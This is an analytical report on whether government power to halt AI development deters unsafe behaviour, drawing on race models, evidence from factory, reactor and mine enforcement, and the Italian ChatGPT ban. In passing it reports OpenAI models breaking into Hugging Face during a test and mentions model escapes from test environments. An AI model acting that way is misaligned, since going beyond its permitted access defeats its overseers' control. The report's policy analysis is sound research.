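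Fear of arbitrary halts discourages other investment too. A company that expects the state to seize or close its business will build fewer data centres, hire fewer researchers, and avoid safety projects that take years to produce results. As the business becomes less valuable, the developer also has less to lose from a halt, so the threat of a legitimate halt has less effect. The German constitutional court reduced this danger for utilities by making the state compensate them for investments they had made relying on its promises.

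Even officials who are not corrupt can be too quick to halt a product. The regulator in Figueroa and colleagues' model values consumers' benefits but ignores the firm's profits. If the benefits and profits are each worth 1 and expected harm is 1.5, the product is worth having, but the regulator would try to ban it. Figueroa and colleagues would forbid bans without proof in such cases. That rule removes the only threat that could have made the firm investigate the harm itself, so a legislature has to choose between risking bans on worthwhile products and risking that firms don't investigate harm.

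### The missing numbers

These models show what to measure, but their conclusions depend on the numbers used. In the basic example, x must exceed 0.2 if high safety costs $100 million, and 0.8 if it costs $400 million. At the original cost, if the gap between the two flag rates is 20 points instead of 50, high safety can only break even, and only if officials act on every flag. Two analysts with different but reasonable estimates could therefore disagree about whether a halting power makes a developer safer.

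Outsiders can roughly estimate the revenue a frontier developer would lose in a halt, but the harm from falling behind is harder to judge, and companies seldom disclose what they spend on safety work. Evaluators could estimate the flag rates by planting known faults in some models and counting how many their tests catch, though real faults may be harder to find than planted ones.

The value of x is the hardest to measure because it is a belief held by the developer's managers. Counting past halts doesn't reveal it, because halts would be rare whether everyone believed the threat and the test was accurate, or everyone ignored the threat. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to compare the safety of companies that face different threats, as some have done in other industries.

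## Models and simulations of rival developers

Rivals make the threat of a halt more serious, because a stopped developer can lose its lead as well as its revenue. But competition also rewards developers that skip safety work, and officials may hesitate to stop one company if a less careful one would take its place.

### A race that rewards cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and a maximum, μ. It then chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

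A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to an equally safe rival is worth s × e, so the expected gain is seε/μ. But with n teams, it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases the cut makes a disaster more likely, for an expected loss of ε/n. The gain and loss are equal when s = μ/(en), so every team chooses that level of safety, or full safety if the formula gives more than 1.

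With μ and enmity (e) both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams, the risk rises to 80 percent because each team is less likely to win and so has less to lose by making a win more dangerous. Lower enmity raises safety considerably, and at e = 0.5, two teams would choose full safety.

More rivals can also make the race safer. If each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams take the risks, and adding teams makes a weak winner less likely. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, the formula in the paper gives a 3 percent risk of disaster for two teams and about 1.3 percent for five. At μ = 1, where skimping on safety matters more than skill, extra teams increase the risk.

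### Stopping every team or only one

Armstrong and colleagues' two-team race has no regulator, but adding one is easy. Suppose officials would certainly halt any project with safety below 0.9. The table shows the results when μ and e are both 1 and neither team knows its own capability or the other's.

| Who faces the threat | Team A's safety | Team B's safety | A's chance of winning | Risk of disaster |
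|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| Both teams | 0.9 | 0.9 | 50% | 10% |
| Team A only | 0.9 | 0.75 | 36% | 20% |

A threat that binds both teams slows them equally, so neither loses its chance of winning. If it binds only team A, team B, which is less careful, becomes the more likely winner. But B is safer than it would be with no threat, because it doesn't have to skimp on safety as much to keep up. In this example, a threat to one team is worse than a threat to both, but still much better than none.

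Carrying out a halt against one team may achieve less than threatening one. Suppose at least three teams know one another's capabilities. The leader then cuts safety only as far as it must to keep the second team from undercutting it, so its safety rises with the size of its lead. If officials remove the leader, the second team wins, and its safety depends on its lead over the third. Assuming that every capability between 0 and μ is equally likely, those two leads are the same size on average, so the halt changes the winner but not the average risk of disaster. Officials who expect this have less reason to act, which makes their threat less credible.

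All these figures depend on the assumed values of μ and e, which nobody has measured for AI companies. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that the model also treats a disaster as equally bad for every team. This assumption fits a global catastrophe better than a data leak that ruins one company.

### Sanctions and over-regulation

*To regulate or not* (2019) instead assumes that a disaster harms only the developer that took the risk. A SAFE developer pays for precautions and moves at speed 1, while an UNSAFE one skips them and moves at a higher speed, s. The first to finish takes a large prize, but an UNSAFE winner loses everything with probability p. The model is evolutionary, meaning that developers tend to copy whoever is doing well rather than calculate their best move.

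When the race is short and the prize large, UNSAFE developers reach the prize s times as fast as SAFE ones but lose it with probability p. Developers as a group therefore do better if all are SAFE when p exceeds 1 − 1/s. But an UNSAFE developer always beats a SAFE rival to the whole prize, so UNSAFE behaviour spreads unless p exceeds 1 − 1/(3s). At s = 1.5, these thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. Between them, competition leads developers to be UNSAFE even though they would all do better if everyone were SAFE.

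*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) added SAFE developers that punish UNSAFE rivals by slowing them down, which also slows the punishers. The sanction closest to a halt stops both the punisher and the rival completely. If the prize is large enough, this sanction gives punishers an advantage over UNSAFE developers throughout the middle range. Weaker sanctions give them an advantage in only part of that range.

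When the risk is below 33 percent, effective sanctions that place little burden on those imposing them still suppress UNSAFE behaviour, even though the group would gain from the extra speed. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. Rewards that speed up SAFE developers avoid this problem, but in the middle range of risk they usually reduce risk-taking less than sanctions do. Han and colleagues therefore favour rewards when the danger of a technology is still unknown, and sanctions when it is clearly high, as with new aircraft.

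This advice depends heavily on who bears the harm. At s = 1.5, a developer with a 30 percent chance of disaster counts as a useful risk-taker in the model. If the disaster could also kill bystanders, a government would be right to stop developers at a far lower risk.

Voluntary commitments are another way to avoid over-regulation. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models pairs of developers that can agree to be SAFE. A developer that breaks the agreement is sanctioned, but one that refuses to sign can take risks without penalty. In simulations with 100 developers and s = 1.5, developers that refused to sign and took risks dominated when the risk was below the 33 percent threshold. Developers that signed and punished cheats did best in the lower part of the middle range, and SAFE developers that made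 no commitment did best at higher risks. Results were similar when an outside institution imposed the sanctions. When punishment was weak, some developers signed and then cheated.

Han (2022), in *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory*, compares the three regimes. Blanket sanctions reduce UNSAFE behaviour whether it hurts or helps the group, while sanctions on broken promises reduce it mainly where it hurts. A halting law based on the second kind of sanction would apply only to companies that had promised to pause and then carried on. It would make pledges harder to abandon than the ones AI companies have weakened or dropped, but the most reckless company could decline to sign.

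### A weak safety floor on one party

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models two companies that build one product in sequence, unlike the direct competitors discussed so far. A general-purpose producer makes a model and chooses how safe it is. A specialist then adapts it for a use such as medical screening and can make it safer. They share the revenue, which rises with the final level of safety. The regulator sets a minimum safety level, or floor, for one or both companies and strictly penalizes any that fall short.

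In the paper's simplest example, revenue equals final safety, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If the companies split the revenue equally and there is no regulation, each adds 0.25, for a total of 0.5, and earns a profit of about 0.19.

Now the regulator requires the specialist to deliver at least 0.49. The producer realises that the specialist must reach this floor even without its help, so it contributes nothing. The specialist adds the full 0.49 and barely breaks even, while the producer's profit rises to 0.245. The rule therefore lowers final safety slightly. On these figures, any floor between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety, and one just above 0.375 lowers it by almost a quarter.

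A minimum safety requirement for both companies can prevent this. If the producer must reach 0.5 and the specialist must bring the total to 1, each adds 0.5 and earns 0.25. Safety doubles and both companies earn more. Regulation lets each company rely on the other to do its share. A simple promise would not have achieved this, because once the producer had added its 0.5, the specialist would have earned more by adding less than 0.5.

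Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak floor on the specialist backfires whenever both companies get a share of the revenue and costs follow the same squared form. The size of the effect depends on the costs and the revenue split. The result also requires the producer to invest in safety voluntarily, because otherwise it would have no contribution to withdraw. In this model it does invest, because customers pay more for a safer product. A law that halts unsafe medical chatbots but sets no standard for the models they are built on would carry this risk.

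### Moving abroad

A developer can limit its losses from a halt by moving to another country. In the basic one-developer example, the chance that officials act on a flag, multiplied by the developer's loss, had to exceed $400 million. If the developer could restart abroad for $300 million, it would never lose more than that, and the threat would be too weak even if officials acted on every flag. A frontier laboratory needs huge numbers of specialised chips, so moving one may cost much more. Controls on those chips therefore strengthen the threat of a halt.

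The other remedy is to halt work in several countries at once. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as research questions how international a halt has to be, how quickly it has to become so, and how governments could use computing power to control AI development.

States deciding whether to agree to this would face a race problem of their own. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can each race towards superintelligence or pause. Racing carries a 15 percent risk of a catastrophe that harms both. If they consider the catastrophe bad enough compared with the benefits of winning, both pause out of self-interest. If they don't, both race, especially when they are nearly level. In some intermediate cases, each would pause if it trusted the other to do the same. In others, the leader pauses and the laggard races, which is what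 critics of a national halt fear.

Roussel and colleagues based the 15 percent figure on surveys of AI researchers and acknowledge considerable uncertainty about it. A pause in their model is also milder than a real halt. It makes a state fully safe but only slows it down, so a state with a large lead can pause and still win. A halt that stopped all work would be harder to accept.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is much bleaker, concluding that rivals race however large the catastrophe might be. The two models differ in how much a state gains by holding back. If a rival will go ahead regardless, and its disaster would hit everyone, a state that pauses gives up the prize and may still suffer the disaster. Fear of a catastrophe therefore supports an agreement only if pausing makes the catastrophe less likely.

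*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines when states would propose, join, obey and end a pause. Its simulations fix the foreign rival's research programme in advance, so they can't show whether that rival would speed up while others were halted. Its values for national interests and monitoring costs are illustrative, and different values could change the result.

### Keeping a model for internal use

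If the law blocks only the release of a model, its developer loses customers but can still use the model to speed up its own research. A $1 billion loss would shrink to $300 million if the model were worth $700 million inside the company. Rivals may also not know how far ahead the developer is.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies how this secrecy affects a race between two firms in a model with no government. Each firm can change its speed at any time, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of the safety research, both risk a disaster that ends their profits. Both firms race when the risk is low. Racing without restraint is no longer stable when the risk is high, and at intermediate levels the firms may settle into either racing or a safe pace.

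A firm can't always reach the safe pace by slowing down on its own. In one example from the paper, a leader that slows while its rival keeps racing earns about 1.5 percent less than if it had raced from the start. The firms can maintain a safe pace if each threatens to race forever once the other exceeds it.

That threat is weaker if a firm sees its rival's progress only when the rival releases a model. With the growth and discount rates from the same example and a constant disaster risk, keeping to the safe pace is worth 0.40 in the example's units. Exceeding it is worth 0.34 if the rival notices immediately and 0.42 if it never does, so a firm gains by cheating if the rival takes long enough to notice. The length of delay needed depends on the assumed rates, and if the disaster risk is high enough, keeping to the safe pace is better however long the delay.

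The remedy is to let officials halt development and internal use, as the FRONTIER Act would, and to make companies report promptly what their unreleased models can do. The case for this is stronger than Fudenberg and Koh's model implies, because they assume that an AI system poses no danger until release. That assumption is contradicted by OpenAI's models, which broke into Hugging Face during a test.

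Fast reporting doesn't always help, however. An earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), models firms that can stop only once, and permanently. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop before the danger passes a certain level. If they learn of it only after a long delay, both may continue until disaster is certain. But when firms also suspect that a rival might be irrational and never stop, somewhat faster news can make matters worse, because each firm waits for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself. A halt that binds both firms on the same day removes this reason to wait.

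Armstrong and colleagues found that a race becomes more dangerous when teams learn how capable their rivals are and then choose a safety level once. This seems to contradict the case for transparency, but the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model learn what their rivals are doing and can respond. Officials could therefore check whether a company had stopped or slowed down without publishing every detail of its AI system's abilities.

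### Telling evaluators less

A developer that finds a serious fault may keep quiet if a report could lead to a halt, as Cruise did about the pedestrian its car had dragged. Suppose a halt costs the developer $1 billion, whether it reports the fault or officials discover it. If officials discover 30 percent of hidden faults, hiding one costs $300 million on average, so a developer that considers only money stays silent.

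If a developer that reported its own fault faced a halt of only twenty days, reporting would cost $200 million and would be cheaper than concealment as long as the chance of discovery was above 20 percent. Below that, officials need heavier penalties for concealment or better ways to find faults themselves, such as independent auditors. Some developers may also test less to avoid finding faults, so the law has to require the tests too.

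The best evidence here on how people behave under such pressures comes from Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes 43 sessions held between September 2020 and July 2024. Most sessions had eight to twelve players, divided into teams that represented governments and technology companies. Each turn, the teams chose policies and decided what to research, and could keep either choice secret.

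Teams agreed to slow AI development or pursue it jointly in only a few games. The person running the game then asked each team in private whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with substantial research capacity defected. In one typical case, a company signed a treaty against advancing AI before the safety research was complete, then continued in secret. American company teams deceived their government much more often than Chinese ones did. Players rarely prioritized audits, which might have exposed the secret work. In quite a few games, the second-place team attacked the leader to stop it from finishing.

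The best outcomes followed years of trust-building and agreements with strong verification. This was partly due to the rules, which made it harder for teams to defect if they had put more effort into verification beforehand.

The three people who ran the sessions had also helped design the game and write the paper, and they judged on the spot whether players' actions succeeded. They completed written records for only 17 of the 43 games. Many players already worked on AI or were training to do so, which made their ideas more realistic, but most had an interest in AI risk. Nobody risked losing a job or being prosecuted for cheating, and the game explicitly gave players the option to cheat. The sessions show that informed people readily think of secret research as a response to a slowdown, but a regulator can't use them to estimate how many real companies would try it.

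## Measured effects of inspections and shutdowns in other industries

Economists have measured how enforcement changes safety in factories, power plants and mines, where there are enough sites to compare. They distinguish specific deterrence, the improvement at a site that officials have inspected or punished, from general deterrence, the improvement at other sites whose owners want to avoid the same treatment. The claim that government power to halt their work makes AI developers safer is mostly about general deterrence, because it is about what developers do before anyone stops them. Specific deterrence is easier to measure, so there is more good evidence about it.

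### Random inspections

Simply comparing inspected and uninspected workplaces is misleading, because inspectors often visit after an accident. Inspected workplaces therefore tend to be more dangerous than average, which makes inspections look harmful. But injuries also tend to fall after a sudden rise, whether or not an inspector comes, which makes inspections look effective.

Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety agency chose some workplaces in dangerous industries at random for inspection. In *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that the agency had not chosen. Inspections reduced injuries by 9.4 percent and the cost of injury claims by 26 percent. In testimony to Congress under the same title, Levine (2012) said there was evidence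 that the improvement lasted at least five years, and reported no detectable loss of jobs or sales.

The main weakness is the comparison group, which the researchers had to build by matching workplaces on industry, region and size because they did not have the list from which the agency had drawn its names. The US Department of Labor rated the causal evidence "moderate" for this reason. The sample also left out companies with more than one site.

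The same researchers later studied a real lottery, in which the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) randomly chose which of the country's most hazardous workplaces to inspect. The draws included 13,251 workplaces between 2001 and 2010. According to Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, being chosen reduced injuries that kept people off work by 3 percent over about four years. If inspections had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 7 percent of the time. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, estimate that an actual inspection reduced these injuries by 9 percent over five years. The estimates probably differ partly because OSHA later inspected 24 percent of the workplaces it had not chosen, and the 3 percent figure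 is not adjusted for that.

Neither study measures how the threat of an inspection affects safety. The uninspected workplaces also knew that an inspector might come, so the comparison doesn't capture any extra care they took for that reason. Levine acknowledged this limit.

More inspections don't always help much. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat to double the inspection rate at randomly chosen plants. The sample was 960 industrial plants, according to the research centre J-PAL. Compliance rose only slightly. The regulator normally concentrated on the plants it expected to be dirtiest, visiting some of them ten times a year and half of all plants less than once. In simulations, inspections that the regulator directed itself cut pollution three times as much as the same number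 of random ones, even though it had poor information about the plants. The simulations depend on a model of how plants respond, but they fit the earlier argument that a threat makes companies safer only if it falls more heavily on careless ones.

### What other companies learn from a penalty

OSHA and its state counterparts inspect fewer than 1% of workplaces a year, so they depend on penalties at one workplace to deter violations at others. In 2009 OSHA began sending press releases to local newspapers and trade publications about workplaces whose penalties exceeded a cutoff, which was $40,000 in most regions. It did not announce the cutoff. A workplace fined $41,000 is probably much like one fined $39,000, except that OSHA publicised only the larger penalty. If nearby companies improved more after a penalty just above the cutoff than after one just below it, publicity is the likely reason.

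*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) used this comparison and found that other workplaces complied much better and had fewer injuries after a press release. It estimated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much. A 2017 draft reported 73 percent fewer violations at workplaces in the same sector within five kilometres. The draft conservatively equated a press release with at least 40 inspections, so the conversion depends heavily on how it is calculated. The method is also most informative about penalties near the cutoff, and shutting down a whole company is far from that cutoff.

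It is less clear that these employers feared the government. In the draft, compliance improved only where labour unions were strong, whether or not the workplace itself had a union. Johnson attributes this to workers' bargaining power, which let them use the news to demand safer conditions or higher pay. If employers had mainly feared an OSHA inspection, compliance should also have improved where unions were weak.

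Ordinary inspections seem to have much less influence on other companies. *Organizational and Geographic Spillover Effects of Regulatory Inspections* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2017) used OSHA's inspection lotteries to measure effects at sites that were not inspected. One inspection reduced the rate of serious injuries by 2.2 percent at the same company's other sites, and by 7.7 percent at those in the same OSHA region. The study detected no effect on other companies, even nearby ones in the same industry. A company has a particular reason to respond at its other sites, because OSHA can treat the same fault there as a repeat violation.

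The size of the penalty may also matter. Johnson's draft cites Shimshack and Ward, who found that environmental inspections ending in a fine reduced violations across a whole state, while inspections without one had no detectable effect. All this suggests that companies learn little from a rival's routine inspection and more from a penalty they hear about. Rivals would certainly hear about a halt to a well-known AI model, but they would learn what to fix only if officials explained their reasons.

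### Penalties that rise for repeat offenders

The EPA fines repeat air polluters more heavily and can designate a plant a "high priority violator". A hypothetical example shows why this may work better than a flat fine. Ten plants each have a fault that will keep causing violations unless the plant spends $100,000 to repair it. None would make the repair to avoid a flat fine of $10,000. If the first fine stays at $10,000 but the second is $200,000, all ten pay the first and then make the repair to avoid the second, and the EPA collects only $100,000. To get the same repairs with a flat fine, the EPA would have to charge each plant more than $100,000, and would collect over $1 million for the first violations alone.

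In *Escalation of Scrutiny*, Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020) modeled when plants invest in pollution controls and fitted the model to enforcement data on 107,705 plants (the sample size comes from a summary by Figueiredo). They estimated that without escalation, pollution damage would rise by 164 percent if total fines stayed the same, and the EPA would have to raise fines by 519 percent to hold damage constant.

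These figures come from simulations. The EPA did not actually remove escalation anywhere, so the results depend on how the model represents plants' expectations and investment costs. The study is still unusually relevant because it tries to measure the value of penalties that companies mostly avoid. However, the heaviest sanctions it covers are large fines and violator status, and it does not estimate what a power to close plants would add.

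### Reactors that lose money when they stop

Changes in the US nuclear industry come closer to a test of how the cost of a shutdown affects safety. Before the late 1990s, state regulators generally let utilities recover their costs from customers, including some of the cost of replacement power when a reactor was down. About half of the country's reactors then passed to companies that sold electricity at market prices. These owners lost revenue whenever a reactor stopped, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept the same power to close it. In the simple model of one developer, L, the loss from a halt, increased while the regulator stayed the same.

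Hausman (2014) compared reactors that changed hands with those that stayed under price regulation, and found that safety had not worsened and may have improved. An earlier version, in Hausman (2013), *Essays in Energy and Environmental Economics*, gives figures for 103 reactors. After a transfer, unplanned power changes fell by 17 percent, fires by 46 percent and serious enforcement actions by 35 percent, though the estimates were imprecise. The reactors also ran more of the time, so there was more time in which accidents could happen. For a given level of output, unplanned power changes fell by 28 percent and serious enforcement actions by 42 percent, and both results were statistically significant.

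Other researchers have challenged the finding on unplanned shutdowns. *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (2019) corrects several problems with data and methods in this line of research and reports a much smaller effect, which is not statistically significant when 2008 and 2009 are excluded. A real effect could be concentrated in those two years, but a result that depends on them is weak support for a general rule.

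Even if safety did improve, the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from fear of the regulator. An unplanned shutdown costs the owner money whether the commission orders it or a turbine breaks. The new owners may also have been better managers. Hausman believes the improvement depended on a strong regulator able to shut unsafe plants, but her comparison doesn't test this because both groups of reactors faced the same regulator.

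Hausman reasons that maintaining a turbine so it doesn't break protects both revenue and safety. Security guards and spent fuel storage do little for output, so a company that cares only about revenue might neglect them. The commission can correct this by closing plants that neglect them, so that the neglect also costs the company revenue. She also warns that an owner expecting to close a plant soon may skip repairs, because it has few future profits to protect.

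The same study found that violations for withholding information from the commission, and for punishing workers who raised safety concerns, became less common after reactors changed owners. Both types of violation are rare, so the evidence is weak, but concealment did not obviously increase when downtime became more costly.

*Uranium Triangle* (2022) found that nuclear reactors that spent 10 percent longer under review for an operating licence later had about 4 percent fewer reportable safety events. Regulators may have found and corrected faults during the longer reviews. But review times were not randomly assigned, and reactors that waited longer may have differed in ways that the study's many controls missed.

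### Orders to withdraw miners

Mining comes closest to a direct test of a power to stop work. The Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) inspects every US surface mine at least twice a year and every underground mine at least four times. When inspectors find a hazard that needs immediate correction, they can issue a withdrawal order, which requires the operator to take equipment out of use or people out of the affected area until the hazard is fixed.

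Yorio, Willmer and Haight (2014), in *Interpreting MSHA Citations Through the Lens of Occupational Health and Safety Management*, studied more than 13,000 mines from 2003 to 2010 to see whether enforcement in one year predicted injuries the next, after allowing for the mine's size, working hours and earlier injuries. Each additional withdrawal order was associated with 0.8 percent fewer injuries up to 2005 and 0.2 percent fewer after that. Larger fines also had almost no effect. Each citation for failing to check for hazards was associated with 4 to 6 percent fewer injuries. Yorio and colleagues suggest that managers learn from such citations how to prevent accidents, while many other citations only identify a hazard.

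This result is only weak evidence that stopping work is useless. Inspectors presumably issue more orders to badly run mines, which would have had more injuries anyway, and that could hide a real benefit. The researchers also tested each type of enforcement in a separate calculation. A mine with many withdrawal orders probably had many citations and fines too, so the estimate for orders doesn't isolate their effect. Every mine in the sample worked under the threat of an order, so the study can't show how dangerous mines would be without that threat.

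MSHA also has a stronger power against mines with a pattern of serious violations. According to MSHA's *Pattern of Violations*, once a mine has received notice, any further violation within 90 days that is likely to cause a serious injury brings a withdrawal order. The mine leaves this status only when a complete inspection finds no such violation. This condition covers the whole mine, and an operator can meet it by improving safety.

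The Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) did not apply this power to the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia, where it might have mattered most. An accident there killed 29 miners on April 5, 2010. According to the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General (2010), a software error had left the mine off MSHA's list of mines with potential patterns of violations. MSHA later revised the rules and predicted fewer accidents, injuries and deaths, but that prediction does not measure the rules' effect.

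None of these studies separates the effect of a power to halt from the effects of fines and inspections. Researchers would need to compare similar companies that faced the same fines and inspections, where officials could shut down some of the companies but not others. Drug trials might offer a partial substitute. The FDA can stop a trial with a clinical hold until the sponsor answers its safety concerns, so researchers could examine whether a hold on one trial changes how the sponsor or its competitors run their other trials. That would measure the response to actual halts. To measure the effect of the threat itself, researchers would still have to find companies that had not faced it.

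### Voluntary programmes

Companies that join voluntary safety programmes often have good records, but this is weak evidence of what the programmes achieve. OSHA reports that members of its Voluntary Protection Programs have far fewer injuries than their industries' averages. Levine pointed out that companies must have a below-average injury rate to join and stay in.

Looking at trends in injury rates doesn't solve the problem. In Levine's example, 100 companies with average injury rates adopt the programme's methods, which have no effect. Two years later, some have fewer injuries by luck, and only those may join, so the members appear to have improved after adopting the methods. A fair evaluation would have to follow all 100 companies, including the ones that never qualified.

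The threat of regulation makes cause and effect even harder to separate. According to Yorio and colleagues, OSHA considered requiring employers to run safety programmes in the late 1980s, but after industry objected, it published voluntary guidelines and reserved the right to regulate later. OSHA put a mandatory standard back on its agenda around 2010. Employers may have adopted the guidelines to avoid a mandatory rule or because they thought the advice was good. The models of voluntary agreements predict more effort when legislation is more likely, but testing that prediction requires knowing how likely each company thought legislation was.

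AI companies' voluntary commitments raise the same difficulties. A developer that signs one may already be more careful than its rivals, and may promise only what it planned to do anyway.

### Applying the results to frontier AI

The percentages from these industries can't serve as forecasts for AI. OSHA's lotteries covered 13,251 workplaces, and the main estimate still fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The Future of Life Institute's survey went to only nine AI developers. Even if a government could threaten some of them at random, the differences between the nine companies would hide an effect of 3 or 9 percent.

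Safety is also much harder to measure in AI than in factories. A broken arm counts as an injury at any factory, and thousands of factories report them. The AI harms that most worry supporters of a power to halt development have not happened, so researchers would have to count smaller events, such as jailbreaks or escapes from test environments. Hausman could not directly measure the risk of a reactor meltdown either, and had to assume that plants with fewer minor events also had a lower risk of disaster. But engineers have decades of experience connecting minor reactor faults to major ones, while nobody has shown that a developer with fewer jailbreaks is less likely to lose control of a model.

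Enforcement can also distort injury counts by changing what companies report. Very large US factories reported more than twice as many injuries after OSHA fined a few of them millions of dollars for poor record-keeping in the late 1980s. Levine and colleagues therefore used insurance claims, because inspections give companies no reason to record those differently. A law allowing government to halt AI development might similarly lead developers to report more incidents even as they became safer, or fewer if they hid them. Independent evaluators could avoid some of this distortion by running the same tests on every developer's models each year.

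The incentives behind these results apply to AI better than the numbers do. AI developers lose revenue when a model is offline, as do the owners of reactors that sell power at market prices. But a reactor fault often shuts down the reactor without any government order, whereas a model that gives dangerous help to a few users can keep earning money from everyone else. Most AI safety work is therefore more like guarding spent fuel than maintaining a turbine, because neglecting it doesn't by itself interrupt revenue. Fear of lost revenue will encourage this work only if officials can detect neglect and are willing to act on it.

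The American Economic Association notes that weaker unions and struggling local newspapers could blunt the effect of press releases. Johnson's finding about publicity may still apply to AI, where few researchers belong to unions, because a halt would make national news and the best researchers can easily find another job. If they objected to their employer's carelessness, managers might listen. This is a conjecture, and some researchers might side with their employer against the government.

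A regulator could copy the EPA's escalation fairly easily. It could begin by requiring a repair, then impose a partial halt, and withdraw the model only if the developer still did nothing. But the EPA can give a polluter a second chance because one violation rarely causes a disaster. A regulator that feared a catastrophe from a single failure would have to escalate when a model failed tests, before it had done any harm.

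## AI systems that governments have switched off

Governments have halted too few AI systems for researchers to compare them statistically, as economists have compared factories and mines. But there are good records of what the developers did after two of the halts. Italy's data-protection authority stopped ChatGPT for four weeks in 2023, and the US Commerce Department stopped Anthropic's Fable 5 for nineteen days in 2026. Both developers changed their products to get the halts lifted. It is harder to tell whether either halt, or the fear of another, made them more careful in general.

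### ChatGPT in Italy

On March 20, 2023, ChatGPT leaked users' conversations and subscribers' payment information, according to *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023), a report by the Italian news agency AGI. Press coverage of the leak led Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, to open an investigation. On March 30 its president issued an emergency order that temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy. OpenAI blocked Italian users in response, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

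Most of the Garante's grounds had little to do with the leak. It said OpenAI had not told people it was collecting their data and had no legal basis for gathering so much of it to train models. Security Affairs' *OpenAI reinstates ChatGPT service in Italy after meeting Garante Privacy's demands* lists two more grounds: that ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people, and that it could give children answers unsuitable for their age, although OpenAI intended the service for users over 13.

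On April 3 OpenAI offered to meet, and its managers spoke to the Garante by video two days later. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) then set out nine demands. OpenAI had until April 30 to meet seven of them, and the halt would end as soon as it did. It had to explain publicly how it used personal data in training, including the data of people who had never used ChatGPT. It had to let people in Italy object to that use and have false information about themselves corrected or erased. It also had to change its legal justification for training on users' data, ask users their age, and turn away minors. For the other two demands, OpenAI had to run an information campaign in the Italian media by May 15 and submit a plan for verifying users' ages by May 31.

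ChatGPT returned to Italy on April 28 (Chan, *OpenAI*, 2023). OpenAI had added a form for opting out of data processing, expanded its privacy policy and linked to it on the sign-up page. It made many of these changes across Europe, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*, so Italy's halt also benefited people elsewhere. The changes gave people more control over their data but did little about other risks. An age check that accepts whatever age a user types in is also easy to get past.

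In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million for several violations, including failing to run the information campaign properly. OpenAI had met the demands it had to satisfy before returning to the Italian market but, in the Garante's view, had failed to meet one that fell due afterwards. This suggests that officials should require developers to meet the most important demands before they can resume service.

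The court of first instance in Rome annulled the Garante's fine on March 18, 2026, without deciding whether OpenAI had broken the law (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). Under EU data law, the regulator in the country where a company has its main or only EU office leads cross-border cases. Ireland's regulator became OpenAI's lead regulator in February 2024, and the judge held that the Garante should then have handed over its case. The judge also noted that national authorities may still take provisional measures when people's rights need urgent protection. Italy can therefore still order an emergency halt, even where only Ireland could impose a fine.

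### What the halt cost Italian users

Officials hesitate to order halts that hurt the public, so the more a halt harms users, the less credible the threat of another one becomes. Economists could measure some of this harm in Italy because the ban on ChatGPT came without warning and neighbouring countries kept access to it.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, reported that the share of Italian programmers who published a new software release fell by about 50 percent in the first two business days after Italy's ChatGPT ban. The fall occurred only among programmers who listed an employer or other organisation. This early result received more weight than the evidence supported, since broader measures of output showed no significant change.

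The same economists replaced that paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024). They followed more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, in Italy, Austria, France and Spain. They compared the four working days before the ban with the four after it and found no significant effect on output overall. Among less experienced users, defined as those who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later, the chance of producing something on a given day rose by about 2 percentage points, from an average of 23 percent. Project owners also accepted more of these users' proposed changes. Experienced users resolved slightly fewer reported problems.

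Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT often gave wrong answers about code and that beginners struggled to notice the errors. Other research on Italy's four-week ban found clearer harm. *Beyond Code* (2025) estimates that Italian developers' productivity fell by 8.7 percent immediately after the ban, and *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (2025) finds that financial analysts' forecasts became less accurate. Today's models write code far better than ChatGPT did in 2023, and many more people depend on them, so a halt of the same length would probably do a country much more harm now.

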